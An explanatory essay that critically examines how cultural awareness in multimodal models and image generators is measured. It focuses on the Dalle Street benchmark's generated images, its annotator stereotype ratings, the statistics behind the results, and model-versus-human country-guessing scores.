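# Measuring cultural awareness in multimodal models with generated images and human stereotype checks

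## What is measured when a model is said to be culturally aware

Tests of cultural awareness in AI check whether a model recognises, or can depict, things that people associate with a particular culture, such as its food, houses, clothes and sometimes manners. Many of these tests use pictures and involve two kinds of system. A multimodal model takes images as well as text and answers in text, so a researcher can show it a photograph and ask about it. An image generator, or text-to-image model, makes an image from a written prompt. Generators can produce thousands of images at little cost, and the country named in each prompt (the country label) can later serve as the correct answer to the question of where the scene is. Several research groups have therefore built tests from generated images and asked people to check whether the images fit the named country.

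*Crossroads of Continents* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2024) describes Dalle Street, a set of 9,935 generated images of 67 countries that includes kitchens in Mongolia. One such image might show an iron stove under a felt roof, with painted cupboards along a round wall. An evaluation could test whether a model can name the country, whether Mongolians would call the kitchen typical, or whether the image fairly represents the kitchens Mongolians cook in.

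A model has a good chance of naming the country, because the room is clearly a ger, the round felt tent that English speakers usually call a yurt. Many Mongolians might also call the image typical, meaning that it is what one expects to see on a calendar. Whether it is fair depends partly on how many households live in gers. In the National Statistics Office of Mongolia's household survey, *HSES 2025* (2026), 36.4% of the 7,859 sampled households lived in gers, 37.2% in single-family houses and 25.3% in apartments. These are raw counts from the sample, so the national shares may differ somewhat. *One-third of Mongolia's one million households live in apartments* (Oyun-Erdene, 2026) gives a higher share for apartments, one-third, and refers to those with full utility services. The share of households in gers also seems to have fallen from 45% in the census file of the National Statistics Office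 of Mongolia's *PHC 2010* (2025). A ger kitchen is therefore common in Mongolia, but most households cook in another kind of home.

If the picture instead showed a fitted kitchen on the sixth floor of a block in Ulaanbaatar, the capital, plenty of Mongolians would recognise it as like their own, and it would represent the country as fairly as the other picture. But a model would have little to distinguish it from a kitchen in Almaty or Novosibirsk. A test that scores models on naming the country would mark the model wrong for failing to place it. If the test's designers respond by dropping the images that nobody can place, only the images of gers will remain.

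A test can measure either the multimodal model that interprets an image or the generator that made it. Showing the image to a multimodal model tests whether the model connects details such as felt walls with Mongolia, while asking people to judge the image tests the generator. When a multimodal model is tested on generated images, the result depends on both systems. A photograph's country label records where it was taken, but a generated image's label records only what the prompt requested, and the generator may have drawn something else. If the prompt requested a Mongolian kitchen, a multimodal model that answers "Mongolia" has matched the generator's version of Mongolia, perhaps because both systems learned from similar pictures on the web. A model that answers "Kazakhstan" may have correctly interpreted a badly drawn image.

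### Countries standing in for cultures

Tests of cultural awareness often use countries to stand in for cultures because countries are convenient, though few people who run the tests would say the two are the same. A country's name fits into a prompt, databases record it, annotators can write theirs on a form, and scores are easy to compare by country. *Back to the Communities* (Kiden, Peter and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 27 studies of culture in generative AI and found that many used a proxy to measure culture and never defined it. It sorts the proxies into demographic ones such as nationality and gender, material ones such as food and clothing, and non-material ones such as festivals and rituals. The studies used demographic proxies most.

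Anthropologists have long objected to treating countries as cultures, because borders came out of colonial histories and political bargains, and cultures extend across them. AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) make this objection to language model benchmarks in *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens*. They mark six of the benchmarks they examined as treating nation-states as cultural units. One of the six, SeaExam, puts Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under a single label. They would keep the nation as one layer alongside local, diasporic and transnational affiliations. Their cases are all text, but the problem is largely the same for images.

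The label "Mongolia" covers herders and office workers, the Kazakhs who make up most of the far western province of Bayan-Ölgii, and the Tuvans of one district in that province. In Ulaanbaatar, well over half the population lives in ger districts, though most residents of those districts do not live in gers. The label leaves out some 200,000 Mongolian nationals abroad. More of them live in South Korea than in any other country, presumably with Korean kitchens. A single generated kitchen can't be expected to show all of this, so a score on such kitchens shouldn't be treated as a score on "Mongolian culture".

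### Awareness, competence and stereotype

In these benchmarks, cultural awareness means recognising or depicting things associated with a culture, usually with country as a proxy for culture. Cultural competence is the wider ability to interpret and represent a culture appropriately, including its norms and internal variety. Recognising a Mongolian ger in a photograph, for example, shows some awareness. Competence would also include knowing where a guest should sit in one and that some Mongolians live in flats.

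*Beyond Aesthetics* (Kannen, Ahmad and colleagues, 2024) introduced CUBE, a benchmark that divides the cultural competence of image generators into awareness and diversity. Awareness is whether a generator reliably and accurately portrays a particular thing, such as a named temple or dish. Diversity is whether it shows more than the same few things when the prompt leaves the choice open, as "image of a Nigerian dish" does. The researchers first built a catalogue of artifacts, meaning material items such as garments, dishes and buildings. They started from general entries like "dish" in Wikidata, a public database of structured facts, followed the links downward for up to four steps, and kept items with a recorded country. They then used the language model GPT-4 Turbo to remove errors and fill gaps. The resulting catalogue has about 300,000 artifacts in food, landmarks and art from eight countries: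 Brazil, France, India, Italy, Japan, Nigeria, Turkey and the United States. They turned 1,000 well-known artifacts into prompts, and three raters from the country concerned judged each image. Raters in India accepted 98.4% of the Indian images from Google's generator Imagen 2 as something one might see in India. Yet the Indian dishes averaged only 2.8 out of 5 for matching the dish in the prompt, so a picture can look convincingly Indian and still show the wrong food. Diversity had almost no correlation with this matching score (0.016), but that figure is an average of 0.44 for landmarks and negative values for food and art, each computed over only eight countries. CUBE does not cover norms or manners, so its "competence" is narrower than the ordinary sense of the word.

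Much of the human checking in this field concerns stereotypes, which are widely held, simplified associations between a group and a trait or object. A stereotype need not be insulting or false. The link between Mongolians and gers is a stereotype, but there is nothing shameful about a ger, and more than a third of the surveyed households live in one. A demeaning depiction lowers the people it shows, for instance by making their kitchen squalid when the prompt didn't call for it. Such a picture might be demeaning even if it is accurate for some household. A false depiction gets the facts wrong, whether or not it is insulting, as a picture of a ger with tatami mats would. Kiden and colleagues recall that when users asked Google's Gemini for Nazi soldiers, it produced racially diverse ones, which were false and also ran against the stereotype.

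Kiden and colleagues also adopt a list of harms from earlier work that includes stereotyping, demeaning depiction and erasure, which is the absence of a group from a system's output. An annotator who sees only a single image can't detect erasure. If a model generates ten Mongolian kitchens and puts them all in gers, each image is accurate for some household and none is demeaning, but the set misrepresents Mongolia because it leaves out houses and flats.

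Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the quality, or construct, it is named after. Nobody can observe cultural awareness directly, so researchers count something they can observe, such as how often a model names the right country. But a model shown a kitchen with a Mongolian flag on the wall can get full marks just by recognizing the flag. In *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*, Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025) criticize researchers who evaluate cultural representation in images for often leaving the construct undefined, so that studies using the same word may be measuring different things. They propose that communities help define it.

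A score's validity depends on how it is used. A country-naming task may be a good way to show that a model has learned less about Mongolia than about Denmark, but it would be poor evidence that a publisher in Ulaanbaatar could trust the model to choose pictures for a cookbook.

### Some arithmetic

Krippendorff's alpha measures how far annotators agree beyond what chance would produce:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

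An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two annotators judge whether each of ten images is typical, answering yes or no, and differ on two. Observed disagreement is 0.2. Expected disagreement is the chance that two answers drawn at random from all twenty would differ. If ten answers are yes and ten are no, that chance is 0.53, and alpha is 1 − 0.2/0.53 = 0.62. If the annotators instead say yes to all eight images they agree on, there are eighteen yes answers and two no answers. Random answers then differ only 19% of the time, and alpha is slightly below zero. The annotators agree on 80% of the images in both cases, but in the second that is no better than chance. The formula is the same for five-point ratings, except that a gap between 1 and 5 counts as more disagreement than a gap between 4 and 5.

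CUBE shows why measures of agreement between raters should be corrected for chance. Kannen and colleagues report a chance-corrected measure, alpha, for how well images matched their prompts, with values of 0.58 among raters in India and 0.09 among raters in France. For whether an image belonged to the country at all, they report how often a majority of the three raters gave the same answer. This was at least 95% in every country, and they conclude that the question is relatively objective. That is weaker evidence than it looks, because three raters choosing at random among the three possible answers (yes, maybe, no) would produce a majority 78% of the time, and raters who mostly say yes would produce one more often. A low alpha is also ambiguous, since it can come from careless raters or from raters who really do see their country differently.

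Mukherjee and colleagues use tf-idf (term frequency–inverse document frequency), a score from text search, to find objects that are frequent in one country's images and rare in the others. They multiply an object's frequency in a country by the inverse of its count across all countries. Suppose a model lists the objects in ten kitchen images for each of three countries. It finds a stove in nine Mongolian kitchens and in 27 kitchens overall, and felt walls in six Mongolian kitchens and nowhere else. With raw counts, the stove scores 9 × 1/27 = 0.33 and the felt walls score 6 × 1/6 = 1, even though more of the Mongolian kitchens have a stove. A high score therefore shows what distinguishes a country from the others, which may be very different from what is usual there.

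This simple version also scores one-off items too highly. A saddle that appears in one Mongolian kitchen and in no other image scores 1 × 1/1 = 1, the same as the felt walls. The more common textbook formula multiplies the item's count by the logarithm of a ratio, the total number of countries divided by the number where the item occurs. That gives 6 × ln 3 ≈ 6.6 for the felt walls, 1.1 for the saddle and 0 for the stove.

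For whole images, researchers compare embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from an image, and engineers train the network so that similar images get similar lists. Cosine similarity treats two lists as vectors and compares their directions. It is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of the vectors' lengths. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, but this example uses two. If the embedding of kitchen A is (3, 4) and that of kitchen B is (4, 3), the sum is 24, each vector has length 5, and the similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. If the embedding of kitchen C is (4, −3), its similarity to A is 0.

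CLIP, a network that OpenAI released in 2021, computes embeddings for both text and images, so researchers can measure how close a picture's embedding is to a caption's. Mukherjee and colleagues use this kind of score with only a country's name as the caption. The result depends on the captions in CLIP's training data. If most web pictures captioned "Mongolia" show gers and steppe, a stereotypical ger kitchen will score as more Mongolian than a kitchen in an Ulaanbaatar flat. Kannen and colleagues used human raters because they judged that the automatic metrics had mostly been trained on data with little cultural diversity.

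### Photographs to compare with

Mukherjee and colleagues use two existing collections of real images alongside their generated ones. One of these, Dollar Street, began as a project of Gapminder, a Swedish foundation that sent photographers to homes around the world for up to a day each. In *The Dollar Street Dataset* (2022), Gaviria Rojas, Diamos and colleagues turned the results into a research dataset of 38,479 photographs, covering 289 household items and scenes from 404 homes in 63 countries. Each photograph is labelled with the household's monthly income per adult, which ranges from $26.99 to $19,671. This figure is an estimate of consumption, adjusted for local prices, and includes the value of food that a family grows for itself. Items are tagged by function, so a photograph of a hand may be tagged "toothbrush" where people clean their teeth with a finger.

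Dollar Street records household income, which a country label leaves out, so researchers can use it to test whether a model does worse on poor homes than on rich ones in the same region. But it has very few photographs from some countries. India has 4,704, while Mongolia has 76 and Canada 45. The average home in the collection supplied about 95, so all the Mongolian photographs may well come from one or two families.

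In *Visually Grounded Reasoning across Languages and Cultures*, Liu, Bugliarello and colleagues (2021) argued that the standard image collections took their concepts from English word lists and their pictures largely from English searches. To build their own dataset, MaRVL, they hired five native speakers each of Indonesian, Mandarin Chinese, Swahili, Tamil and Turkish, and asked them to name common, concrete things from their own culture in 18 fields of life. They kept a concept only if at least two of the five had named it, which left 86 to 96 concepts per language. About a fifth of these have no entry in WordNet, the English database behind the older collections. Native speakers then searched the web for a dozen pictures of each concept, choosing what speakers of the language would commonly see. The finished dataset uses 4,914 images.

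Liu and colleagues intended the images for a reasoning task, in which a model reads a statement about two pictures in one of five languages and decides whether it is true. People were right 96% of the time. Mukherjee and colleagues reuse the pictures to test geography and assign each language a region, labelling the Swahili speakers' choices as Eastern Africa and the Tamil speakers' choices as Southern Asia. But the people who picked the images had answered a question about speakers of their language rather than a region, and Mukherjee and colleagues themselves list Tanzania, Kenya and Rwanda for Swahili alone.

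## Dalle Street: making the images and asking people whether they are typical

Mukherjee and colleagues generated their own images because existing datasets, they said in their conference slides, did not cover countries and concepts in a balanced way. Of the 4,137 Dollar Street photographs they could use, 839 came from Southern Asia and only 12 from Central America. Taking more photographs to fill the gap would have meant finding more households in Guatemala, whereas they could generate more images by sending more prompts to DALL-E 3, an image generator that OpenAI released in 2023. The whole generated set cost about $800, or eight cents an image. The paper dates from 2024, and WACV, a computer vision conference, published it in February 2025.

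### Ten concepts in 67 countries

The concepts also come from Dollar Street. Mukherjee and colleagues discarded photographs with more than one label, categories that lacked photographs from some regions, and categories with subjective names. Their annotators then chose ten categories that they all considered relevant to cultural awareness: cars, cups and glasses, family snapshots, front doors, homes, kitchens, plates of food, social drinks, wall decorations and wardrobes. Most of these concern domestic life, and Dalle Street has no category for schools or places of worship.

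The countries are the 63 in Dollar Street plus Bulgaria, Greece, Latvia and Lithuania, which the researchers added as new annotators joined the project. The researchers sorted all 67 into 19 subregions using the UN geoscheme.

The researchers filled in the template "A typical scene of {category} in {country}, culturally accurate and detailed" for each of the 670 pairings of a concept with a country. They used both of DALL-E 3's styles, "vivid", which is hyper-real and dramatic, and "natural", which is more realistic. Ten images in each style would have made 20 per pairing, or 13,400 in total. They generated 9,935, an average of 14.8 per pairing, because OpenAI's content filters blocked some requests and the budget was limited.

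The subregions differ a good deal in size. The table compares some of them with the Dollar Street photographs the researchers used, and its country counts follow the UN scheme.

| Subregion | Countries | Dalle Street images | Dollar Street photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern Africa | 8 | 1,052 | 310 |
| Western Africa | 6 | 888 | 262 |
| South-eastern Asia | 6 | 840 | 578 |
| Northern America | 2 | 465 | 317 |
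| Middle Africa | 1 | 303 | 107 |
| Central America | 2 | 176 | 12 |
| Melanesia | 1 | 147 | 14 |
| Southern Africa | 1 | 139 | 60 |

Eastern Africa has over seven times as many images as Southern Africa, mostly because it includes eight countries and Southern Africa only one. The number of images per country is fairly even, at around 148. Averaging a model's score over all the images therefore gives Eastern Africa over seven times as much weight as Southern Africa.

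Some of the image counts by subregion are odd. Cameroon is the only Middle African country on the list, yet the subregion has 303 images, when the plan was for 200 per country. The United States and Canada have 465 images between them, while Mexico and Guatemala have only 176. The researchers probably filed Burundi under Middle Africa and Mexico under Northern America, which would even out the numbers. One caption in the paper also lists Iran under Western Asia, although the UN scheme puts it in Southern Asia, and includes Oman, which is not among the 67 countries. Misfiling a country doesn't affect its images, but it matters later, when the subregion serves as the correct answer for a model guessing where an image comes from.

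### Requesting the typical

The word "typical" in the template limits what anyone can conclude from the pictures. In the Mongolian kitchen example, houses narrowly outnumbered gers in the household survey. A generator could draw a kitchen in a house all twenty times if "typical" means "most common", or in a ger all twenty times if it means "what people picture when they think of Mongolia". Either set would fit the prompt, but neither would show the mixture of homes in the country.

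The Dalle Street researchers requested one typical scene at a time, so a row of ger kitchens isn't enough to show that DALL-E 3 reduces Mongolia to gers. Open prompts like Kannen and colleagues' "Nigerian dish" are a fairer test of variety.

The stereotypes would very likely have appeared even without the word "typical" in the prompt, judging by Hall, Bell and colleagues' *Towards Geographic Inclusion in the Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models* (2024). They gave two older generators prompts of the form "{object} in {region}", without "typical", and compared the results with photographs from GeoDE, a collection of everyday objects from several world regions. The generated cars, cooking pots and storefronts for Africa and Southeast Asia often appeared with rudimentary infrastructure, cheap tools and vibrant colours that were absent from the photographs. European objects tended to stand in cobbled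 alleys. But those were different generators, and Mukherjee and colleagues did not run their own template without "typical", so the word's share of the effect in Dalle Street is unknown.

Mukherjee and colleagues plausibly attribute such pictures to the captions that generators learn from, citing earlier work on LAION, a huge public collection of captioned web images. A Greek having dinner at home is unlikely to write "in Greece" under the photograph, but a tourist having moussaka probably will, so a generator learns what "Greece" looks like largely from visitors. The researchers suspect that travel websites also explain why some countries' images lean towards one colour, such as the blue of their Greek scenes.

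The phrase "culturally accurate" in the prompt could only steer DALL-E 3 towards whatever it had learned to associate with those words, because the model had no reference against which to check, for example, a Mongolian stove. A language model also rewrote each prompt before DALL-E 3 received it, so the template was only a starting point.

### Fourteen annotators and one statement

For the human check, the researchers drew a random sample of about 300 images, roughly 3% of the set. They recruited 14 annotators from computer science labs at a university and from their own social connections. All lived in the United States and were aged 25 to 40. Graduate students made up 40% of the group, and the rest included computer science faculty and people in other professions. Each annotator received a $20 gift card for two sessions totaling about two and a half hours.

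Annotators first did the longer session, in which they saw an image without its country label and guessed where the scene was. In the shorter session that followed, they saw the label and rated the image's appropriateness. This order kept them from learning the answers before they guessed.

Annotators rated how much they agreed, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"), that the image is "one of the possible (stereo)typical representation of the mentioned category" for the country mentioned. Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos give this wording in the supplement to their paper.

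Annotators also had to justify their answers. In the guessing session, they typed at least one clue, adding a question mark if they were unsure what the object was ("headgear?"). They then drew at least one bounding box (a rectangle around part of the image), described its contents and marked it as a clue, a stereotypical clue or a confusing element. For example, a box around a basket of baguettes might be marked as a stereotypical clue for France. In the rating session, they again picked at least one clue to go with their rating.

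Under the instructions, whether a clue counts as stereotypical or ordinary depends on what the annotator knows about the country. A stereotypical clue is something the annotator knows to be associated with the country, like naan with India. An ordinary clue is something that helps with the guess when the annotator doesn't know enough to say what the stereotypes are, like sand for an island country. Someone who knows Bolivia well will therefore mark more stereotypes in the same Bolivian kitchen than someone who doesn't.

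### The ratings

A chart in the paper gives the share of each answer. The percentages correspond exactly to whole numbers out of 304, the number of images the researchers mention in the text.

| Rating | Share | Count out of 304 |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 19.4% | 59 |
| Agree | 40.8% | 124 |
| Neither agree nor disagree | 34.5% | 105 |
| Disagree | 4.6% | 14 |
| Strongly disagree | 0.7% | 2 |

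About 60% of the answers are favourable, and Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that the images effectively represent associations at the country level. They write that only 2 of the 304 images met with disagreement, but that figure counts only strong disagreement. Their percentages imply a total of 16, or about 5%, so the error doesn't change the overall result much.

The statement is very easy to agree with. An image need only be "one of the possible" representations, so an image of a kitchen in a ger qualifies for Mongolia no matter how many Mongolians cook elsewhere. The word "(stereo)typical" also combines two different judgments. Annotators should agree if the kitchen looks just like their aunt's, but also if they think it's a cliché and have never seen one like it. To disagree, they would have to be confident that what the image shows is neither common in the country nor a common stereotype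 of it. Someone who has never been to Togo can rarely be that sure about an image of a kitchen there.

A high rating therefore means something like "recognisable as a stereotype, or at least compatible with one". It doesn't establish that the picture is accurate. For example, someone who knows that Mongolians have gers but not what they put on the floor might give a 4 to a picture of a ger with tatami mats.

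The question format may also have raised the figures. In *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options*, Saris, Revilla and colleagues (2010) point to more than five decades of research on acquiescence, people's tendency to agree with whatever statement they are given. The usual remedy is to put the scale in the question, for instance by asking how typical an image is, from "not at all" to "very".

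When the country label was hidden, annotators named the right country for between 4% and 47% of the images, depending on the person. Once they could see the label, 60% of the ratings were favourable. These results are compatible, because it is much easier to accept a picture as Burundian than to pick Burundi out of 67 countries. But they suggest that many of the favourable ratings mean only that nothing in the picture clashed with the label. The researchers could have tested this by giving some of the images a wrong label. If annotators had accepted the Burundian kitchens just as readily when they were labelled Rwandan, the ratings would have had little to do with Burundi. The researchers report no such control, and every image in the sample was labelled with the country it was generated to depict.

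Comparing the generated images with photographs would also help, because raters would not have to rely only on their own expectations. In *Diffusion Models Through a Global Lens* (2025), raters from each country compared generated images with real ones.

### What the annotators knew

The 14 annotators can't have known all 67 countries well, since even if each had grown up in a different one, 53 countries would have had no native among them. Mukherjee and colleagues write in the supplement that the annotators were native to, or had lived in, countries in all four of the dataset's major regions, and that this makes them "a strong sample of opinions". The sentence is missing the number of countries and reads "in more than countries". The image sample was also small. Its 304 images average four or five per country and cover fewer than half of the 670 pairings of concept and country.

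The clues show the limits of the annotators' knowledge. Mukherjee and colleagues publish three for each country, such as baguette, cheese and wine for France, and yurt, dumplings and clothing for Mongolia. The unspecified clue "clothing" appears for 14 countries. For ten countries, eight of them in Africa, one clue only describes the people, as in "black people" or "african people". Burkina Faso gets "dry", "black people" and "straw basket". Such clues might help someone place a picture on a continent, but not distinguish Burkina Faso from Togo. Indonesia gets "buddhism", though it has the largest Muslim population of any country. Pakistan gets "sombrero", perhaps because someone saw a broad-brimmed hat in a Pakistani scene, or perhaps because the list includes a wrong guess. The researchers warn that the clues are subjective and may be inaccurate.

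Outsiders' judgments can be useful as well as insiders'. Hall and colleagues collected more than 65,000 annotations from people in Africa, Europe and Southeast Asia. For every image, one person from each region said which regions had similar objects and backgrounds. The annotators often disagreed about whether exaggerated, stereotyped images represented a region. Hall and colleagues recommend collecting judgments from people both inside and outside the region shown, and telling annotators whether to apply a fixed definition or their own interpretation. Outsiders are good judges of what outsiders imagine, so the 14 annotators were a reasonable choice for checking whether a picture of Ghana matches the image of Ghana that circulates among educated people in the United States. They were a poor choice for finding out what Ghanaian kitchens look like. *CulturalFrames* (2025), which focuses on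 the expectations of people in the country shown, had between 25 and 83 annotators for each of its ten countries.

### A third of the answers were neutral

The 105 neutral answers are hard to interpret. "Neither agree nor disagree" might mean that some details of an image look typical and others don't, or that the annotator has no idea. Mukherjee and colleagues lean towards the second reading, writing that participants tended to choose this answer when unsure.

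Survey research gives some support for that. Sturgis, Roberts and Smith (2014), in *Middle Alternatives Revisited*, asked each of about 3,100 people in Britain about one of three little-discussed issues: the performance of the European Commission, the importance of nanotechnology, or the risks of genetically modified food. Those who gave the middle answer were then asked what they meant by it. Depending on the issue, between 69% and 84% of them turned out to have no opinion, and only 13% to 26% held a view that was really in the middle. In a second survey, offering half the respondents an explicit "don't know" did not reduce the number of middle answers. Sturgis and colleagues also found that people who gave a middle answer to conceal a "don't know" were more likely to say they were interested in the subject than people who admitted not knowing. They attribute this to embarrassment, since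 people who feel obliged to have a view would prefer not to admit they have none.

Sturgis and colleagues asked about politics in face-to-face interviews and deliberately chose obscure issues, so their proportions may not carry over to people rating pictures on a screen. Still, a volunteer in a study of cultural awareness who sees a wardrobe marked "Kyrgyzstan" is in a rather similar position to their respondents.

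The share of images judged appropriate is 60% if these answers count as lukewarm judgments, and 92% (183 of the remaining 199) if they all mean "don't know" and are excluded. Neither figure is obviously right. The second looks better for Dalle Street, but using it means accepting that the annotators couldn't judge a third of the images. A follow-up question like the one Sturgis and colleagues used would have separated the two kinds of neutral answer.

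Researchers have not settled on how to handle annotators' uncertainty. In a check for *SoS* (2026), a study of prompts in several languages, three annotators matched images to one of five cultures. They were told to pick the most likely culture even when unsure, so the data don't show which answers they doubted.

### What the researchers were after

Some of these complaints are partly unfair, because collecting stereotypes was a large part of what Mukherjee and colleagues wanted to do. They describe the associations they study as implicit and "potentially stereotypical" in the published abstract, and their definition of appropriateness explicitly allows stereotypes. They use the images to list the artifacts that the models associate with each country, and they want the strongest associations examined for possible harm. Recognisable clichés are useful for that work, and checking that most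 images are recognisable is roughly sufficient. Choosing only accurate pictures would have removed the stereotypes they wanted to examine.

Mukherjee and colleagues also present Dalle Street as a benchmark of cultural awareness, on which a model does well by naming the right part of the world. This is a problem because the benchmark treats the images as examples of what a country looks like, but people checked them only as possible stereotypes. Fourteen people in the United States looked at 3% of the 9,935 images and mostly agreed that they fit that description. The abstract describes the whole dataset as "validated by humans", which a reader could easily take to mean that people had inspected every image and found them faithful.

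### Gaps in the reporting

The paper and its supplement give different impressions of how many people rated each image. According to the supplement, 14 people annotated 300 samples each, which makes 4,200 ratings, but the published percentages fit a total of 304. The annotators may have divided the images among themselves, at about 22 each, or several people may have rated every image and the researchers combined their answers into one, by an average or a majority vote. In the second case, an image rated "neutral" could be one that half the annotators found typical and the other half rejected. Hall and colleagues advise against majority votes because they conceal this sort of uncertainty.

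The figure of 4,200 is doubtful for other reasons. The rating session typically took 30 minutes, so 300 ratings would leave six seconds for each, including the time to choose a clue. The accuracy figures for the guessing session correspond to whole numbers of correct guesses if each person saw 128 to 144 images, about half of the stated 300. The total in the supplement also includes 8,200 annotations for the two sessions instead of 8,400.

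The titles of the two studies also seem to be swapped in the supplement. The instructions for guessing the country appear under the title about checking image quality, and the appropriateness statement appears under the one about testing human performance. It is still clear which session was which because, according to the instructions, the second session reveals the true labels.

The most serious omission is a measure of agreement for the ratings, such as Krippendorff's alpha, which neither the paper nor the supplement reports. The researchers evidently thought about consistency, since they dropped a question from a later study of edited images when the answers "vary widely". Kiden and colleagues do report alpha, and found that agreement tended to be higher in more homogeneous groups.

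The percentages don't show whether the annotators agreed with each other about the images. Two annotators who ignored the images and picked ratings at random, in the proportions of the table above, would give the same rating about a third of the time and come within one point of each other 80% of the time. Most answers could be "agree" or "neutral" whether or not the annotators shared a view of which images were typical. The researchers could still calculate alpha from their records if each image had several ratings, but if each had only one, no one can tell whether the annotators agreed.

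## Dalle Street: asking models and people where an image comes from

Mukherjee and colleagues used the images to test GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could take images, and LLaVA-NeXT, a multimodal model that anyone could download. Each model saw one image at a time and had to name, in one to three words, the UN subregion it came from, without a list of options. For a Mongolian kitchen, the correct answer is "Eastern Asia".

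The researchers chose subregions because the models refused more often when asked about countries. The UN scheme is also on Wikipedia, which most language models are trained on. But a model can name the right subregion for the wrong reason. A model that mistakes the kitchen for a Japanese one answers "Eastern Asia" and scores a point, while a model that mistakes the ger for a Kazakh one answers "Central Asia" and scores nothing, even though its guess is much closer.

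### The 2024 scores

| Images | Subregions | LLaVA-NeXT | GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dalle Street (generated) | 19 | 78.1% | 56.3% |
| Dollar Street (photographs of homes) | 19 | 36.8% | 36.3% |
| MaRVL (pictures chosen by native speakers) | 5 | 19.1% | 41.6% |

Both models are now obsolete, so these figures are mainly of historical interest. GPT-4V's scores understate what it could recognise, because it often declined to answer on content policy grounds and each refusal counted as an error. LLaVA scored 22 points higher on Dalle Street, perhaps partly because it guessed more often. When LLaVA was wrong, it tended to answer "South America".

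LLaVA's score of 19.1% on MaRVL is poor, because answering "Eastern Asia" for every picture would have scored 22.5%. Mukherjee and colleagues describe the result as about as good as random guessing, since a guess among MaRVL's five subregions would be right 20% of the time. However, the model was not told that only those five were possible. A random guess among all 19 subregions would be right about 5% of the time, so LLaVA may have recognised something.

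Oddly, both models matched the answer key on all of the roughly 600 generated images for Western Asia, even GPT-4V, which often refused to answer for other regions. The researchers had wrongly included Iran in Western Asia. They had also told the models to follow the UN scheme strictly, and a model that did so would have lost points on the Iran images. Since neither model lost any, both apparently made the same mistake as the researchers.

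### How people did

The 14 annotators also guessed where a sample of the generated images came from. They named the right country 22.2% of the time, the right subregion 47.6% and the right continent 77.8%. Both models identified the subregion more accurately than the annotators did, and Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that the models perform better than humans.

The individual scores in Mukherjee and colleagues' supplement range from 3.6% to 46.5% by country and from 17.9% to 70.1% by subregion. Three of the 14 people beat GPT-4V by subregion, though nobody matched LLaVA. The plain average of the 14 scores is 18.5% by country and 42.7% by subregion, lower than the published averages. Everyone judged a similar number of images, so the published figures probably combine the answers in some other way.

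The comparison between people and models is hard to call fair. People could make up to five guesses per image, while a model had one answer. If one correct guess was enough, the chance of success by random guessing would rise from 1.5% with one pick to 7.5% with five for the 67 countries, and from 5% to 26% for the 19 subregions. The instructions also reminded people, but not the models, that an AI had made the image from a prompt, which is a strong hint to look for clichés.

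On the other hand, people could name a subregion or continent when they weren't sure of the country. Someone who wrote only "Africa" for a Togolese kitchen got no credit for country or subregion, whereas the models' prompt instructed them to make an educated guess at the subregion. The models' scores also cover all 9,935 images, while the people's cover only a few hundred. The safest conclusion is that LLaVA matched DALL-E 3's labels more often than 14 US residents did. This provides little evidence of how well people who know the countries would do.

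### Rich homes and poor homes

The researchers also checked how accuracy varied with wealth, using Dollar Street's income figures to divide each continent's photographs into four groups. GPT-4V did better on the poorer groups in Africa and Asia, better on the richer groups in the Americas, and about equally well on all four in Europe. Mukherjee and colleagues cautiously suggest that the model associates Africa with poverty and America with wealth.

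This is plausible for Africa, where a model with that association would tend to place a well-off family's fitted kitchen outside the continent. But the result for the Americas may have a simpler explanation. Northern America supplies 317 of the region's 832 photographs, and its homes are presumably concentrated in the richer groups, while homes in Haiti or Bolivia fall mostly in the poorer ones. The richest group may therefore test little more than whether GPT-4V recognises the United States. Comparing rich and poor homes within a single country would settle this, but Dollar Street has too few homes in most countries.

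### Why the generated images were easier

LLaVA scored 41 points higher on the generated images than on the Dollar Street photographs, and GPT-4V scored 20 points higher. Mukherjee and colleagues suspect that LLaVA had learned stereotypes that the generated images also contain, which would make the test partly circular.

DALL-E 3 draws what it has learned to associate with a country's name, and nobody compares the image with the actual country. The tested model scores a point if it identifies the right country from the image.

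Suppose DALL-E 3 and the model being tested have both learned to associate Bulgaria with spanakopita, a Greek spinach pie. (GPT-4V did list spanakopita among the objects in the Bulgarian images, though it may have misnamed banitsa, a similar Bulgarian pastry.) DALL-E 3 draws the pie, and the tested model answers "Eastern Europe", which is marked correct. A Bulgarian who recognises the pie as Greek and answers "Southern Europe" is marked wrong. A high score on such images would show that the two models share an association, which could be false.

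An association that both systems share can be true. Many Mongolian homes are gers, so a model that links gers with Mongolia has learned something about the country. But the score is the same whether the shared association is true or false.

The argument also assumes that the two systems learned from similar material, which is likely but hard to check for closed models. In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) examined English captions for 20 everyday things in three large public collections of captioned images. Of the captions that gave a location, 48% referred to the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada and only 3.8% to African countries. In one collection, Re-LAION, 83% of the captions that mentioned a kitchen named no place. If closed collections are similar, a fairly small number of pictures may determine what both kinds of system associate with a kitchen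 in Togo.

The gap has other possible explanations, the most obvious being that the generated images contain more clues. The prompt specified a "typical" and "detailed" scene, so the Mongolian kitchen has felt walls and painted cupboards, while a Dollar Street photograph may show just a cup on a table. The kitchen would be easier to place even for someone who shared none of DALL-E 3's stereotypes.

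The generated images are probably also less varied than real photographs. Basu and colleagues compared photographs with images from Stable Diffusion v1.3, an older open generator, using the prompt "photo of a {entity} in {country}" and making 250 images for each pair of entity and country. The photographs were 2.7 times as varied, on a measure that estimates how many effectively different images a set contains. Most of the generated images were moderately realistic, but together they covered almost none of the photographs' range. If a set of Mongolian kitchens includes none in flats, it leaves out the images that are hardest to place, which raises a model's average score.

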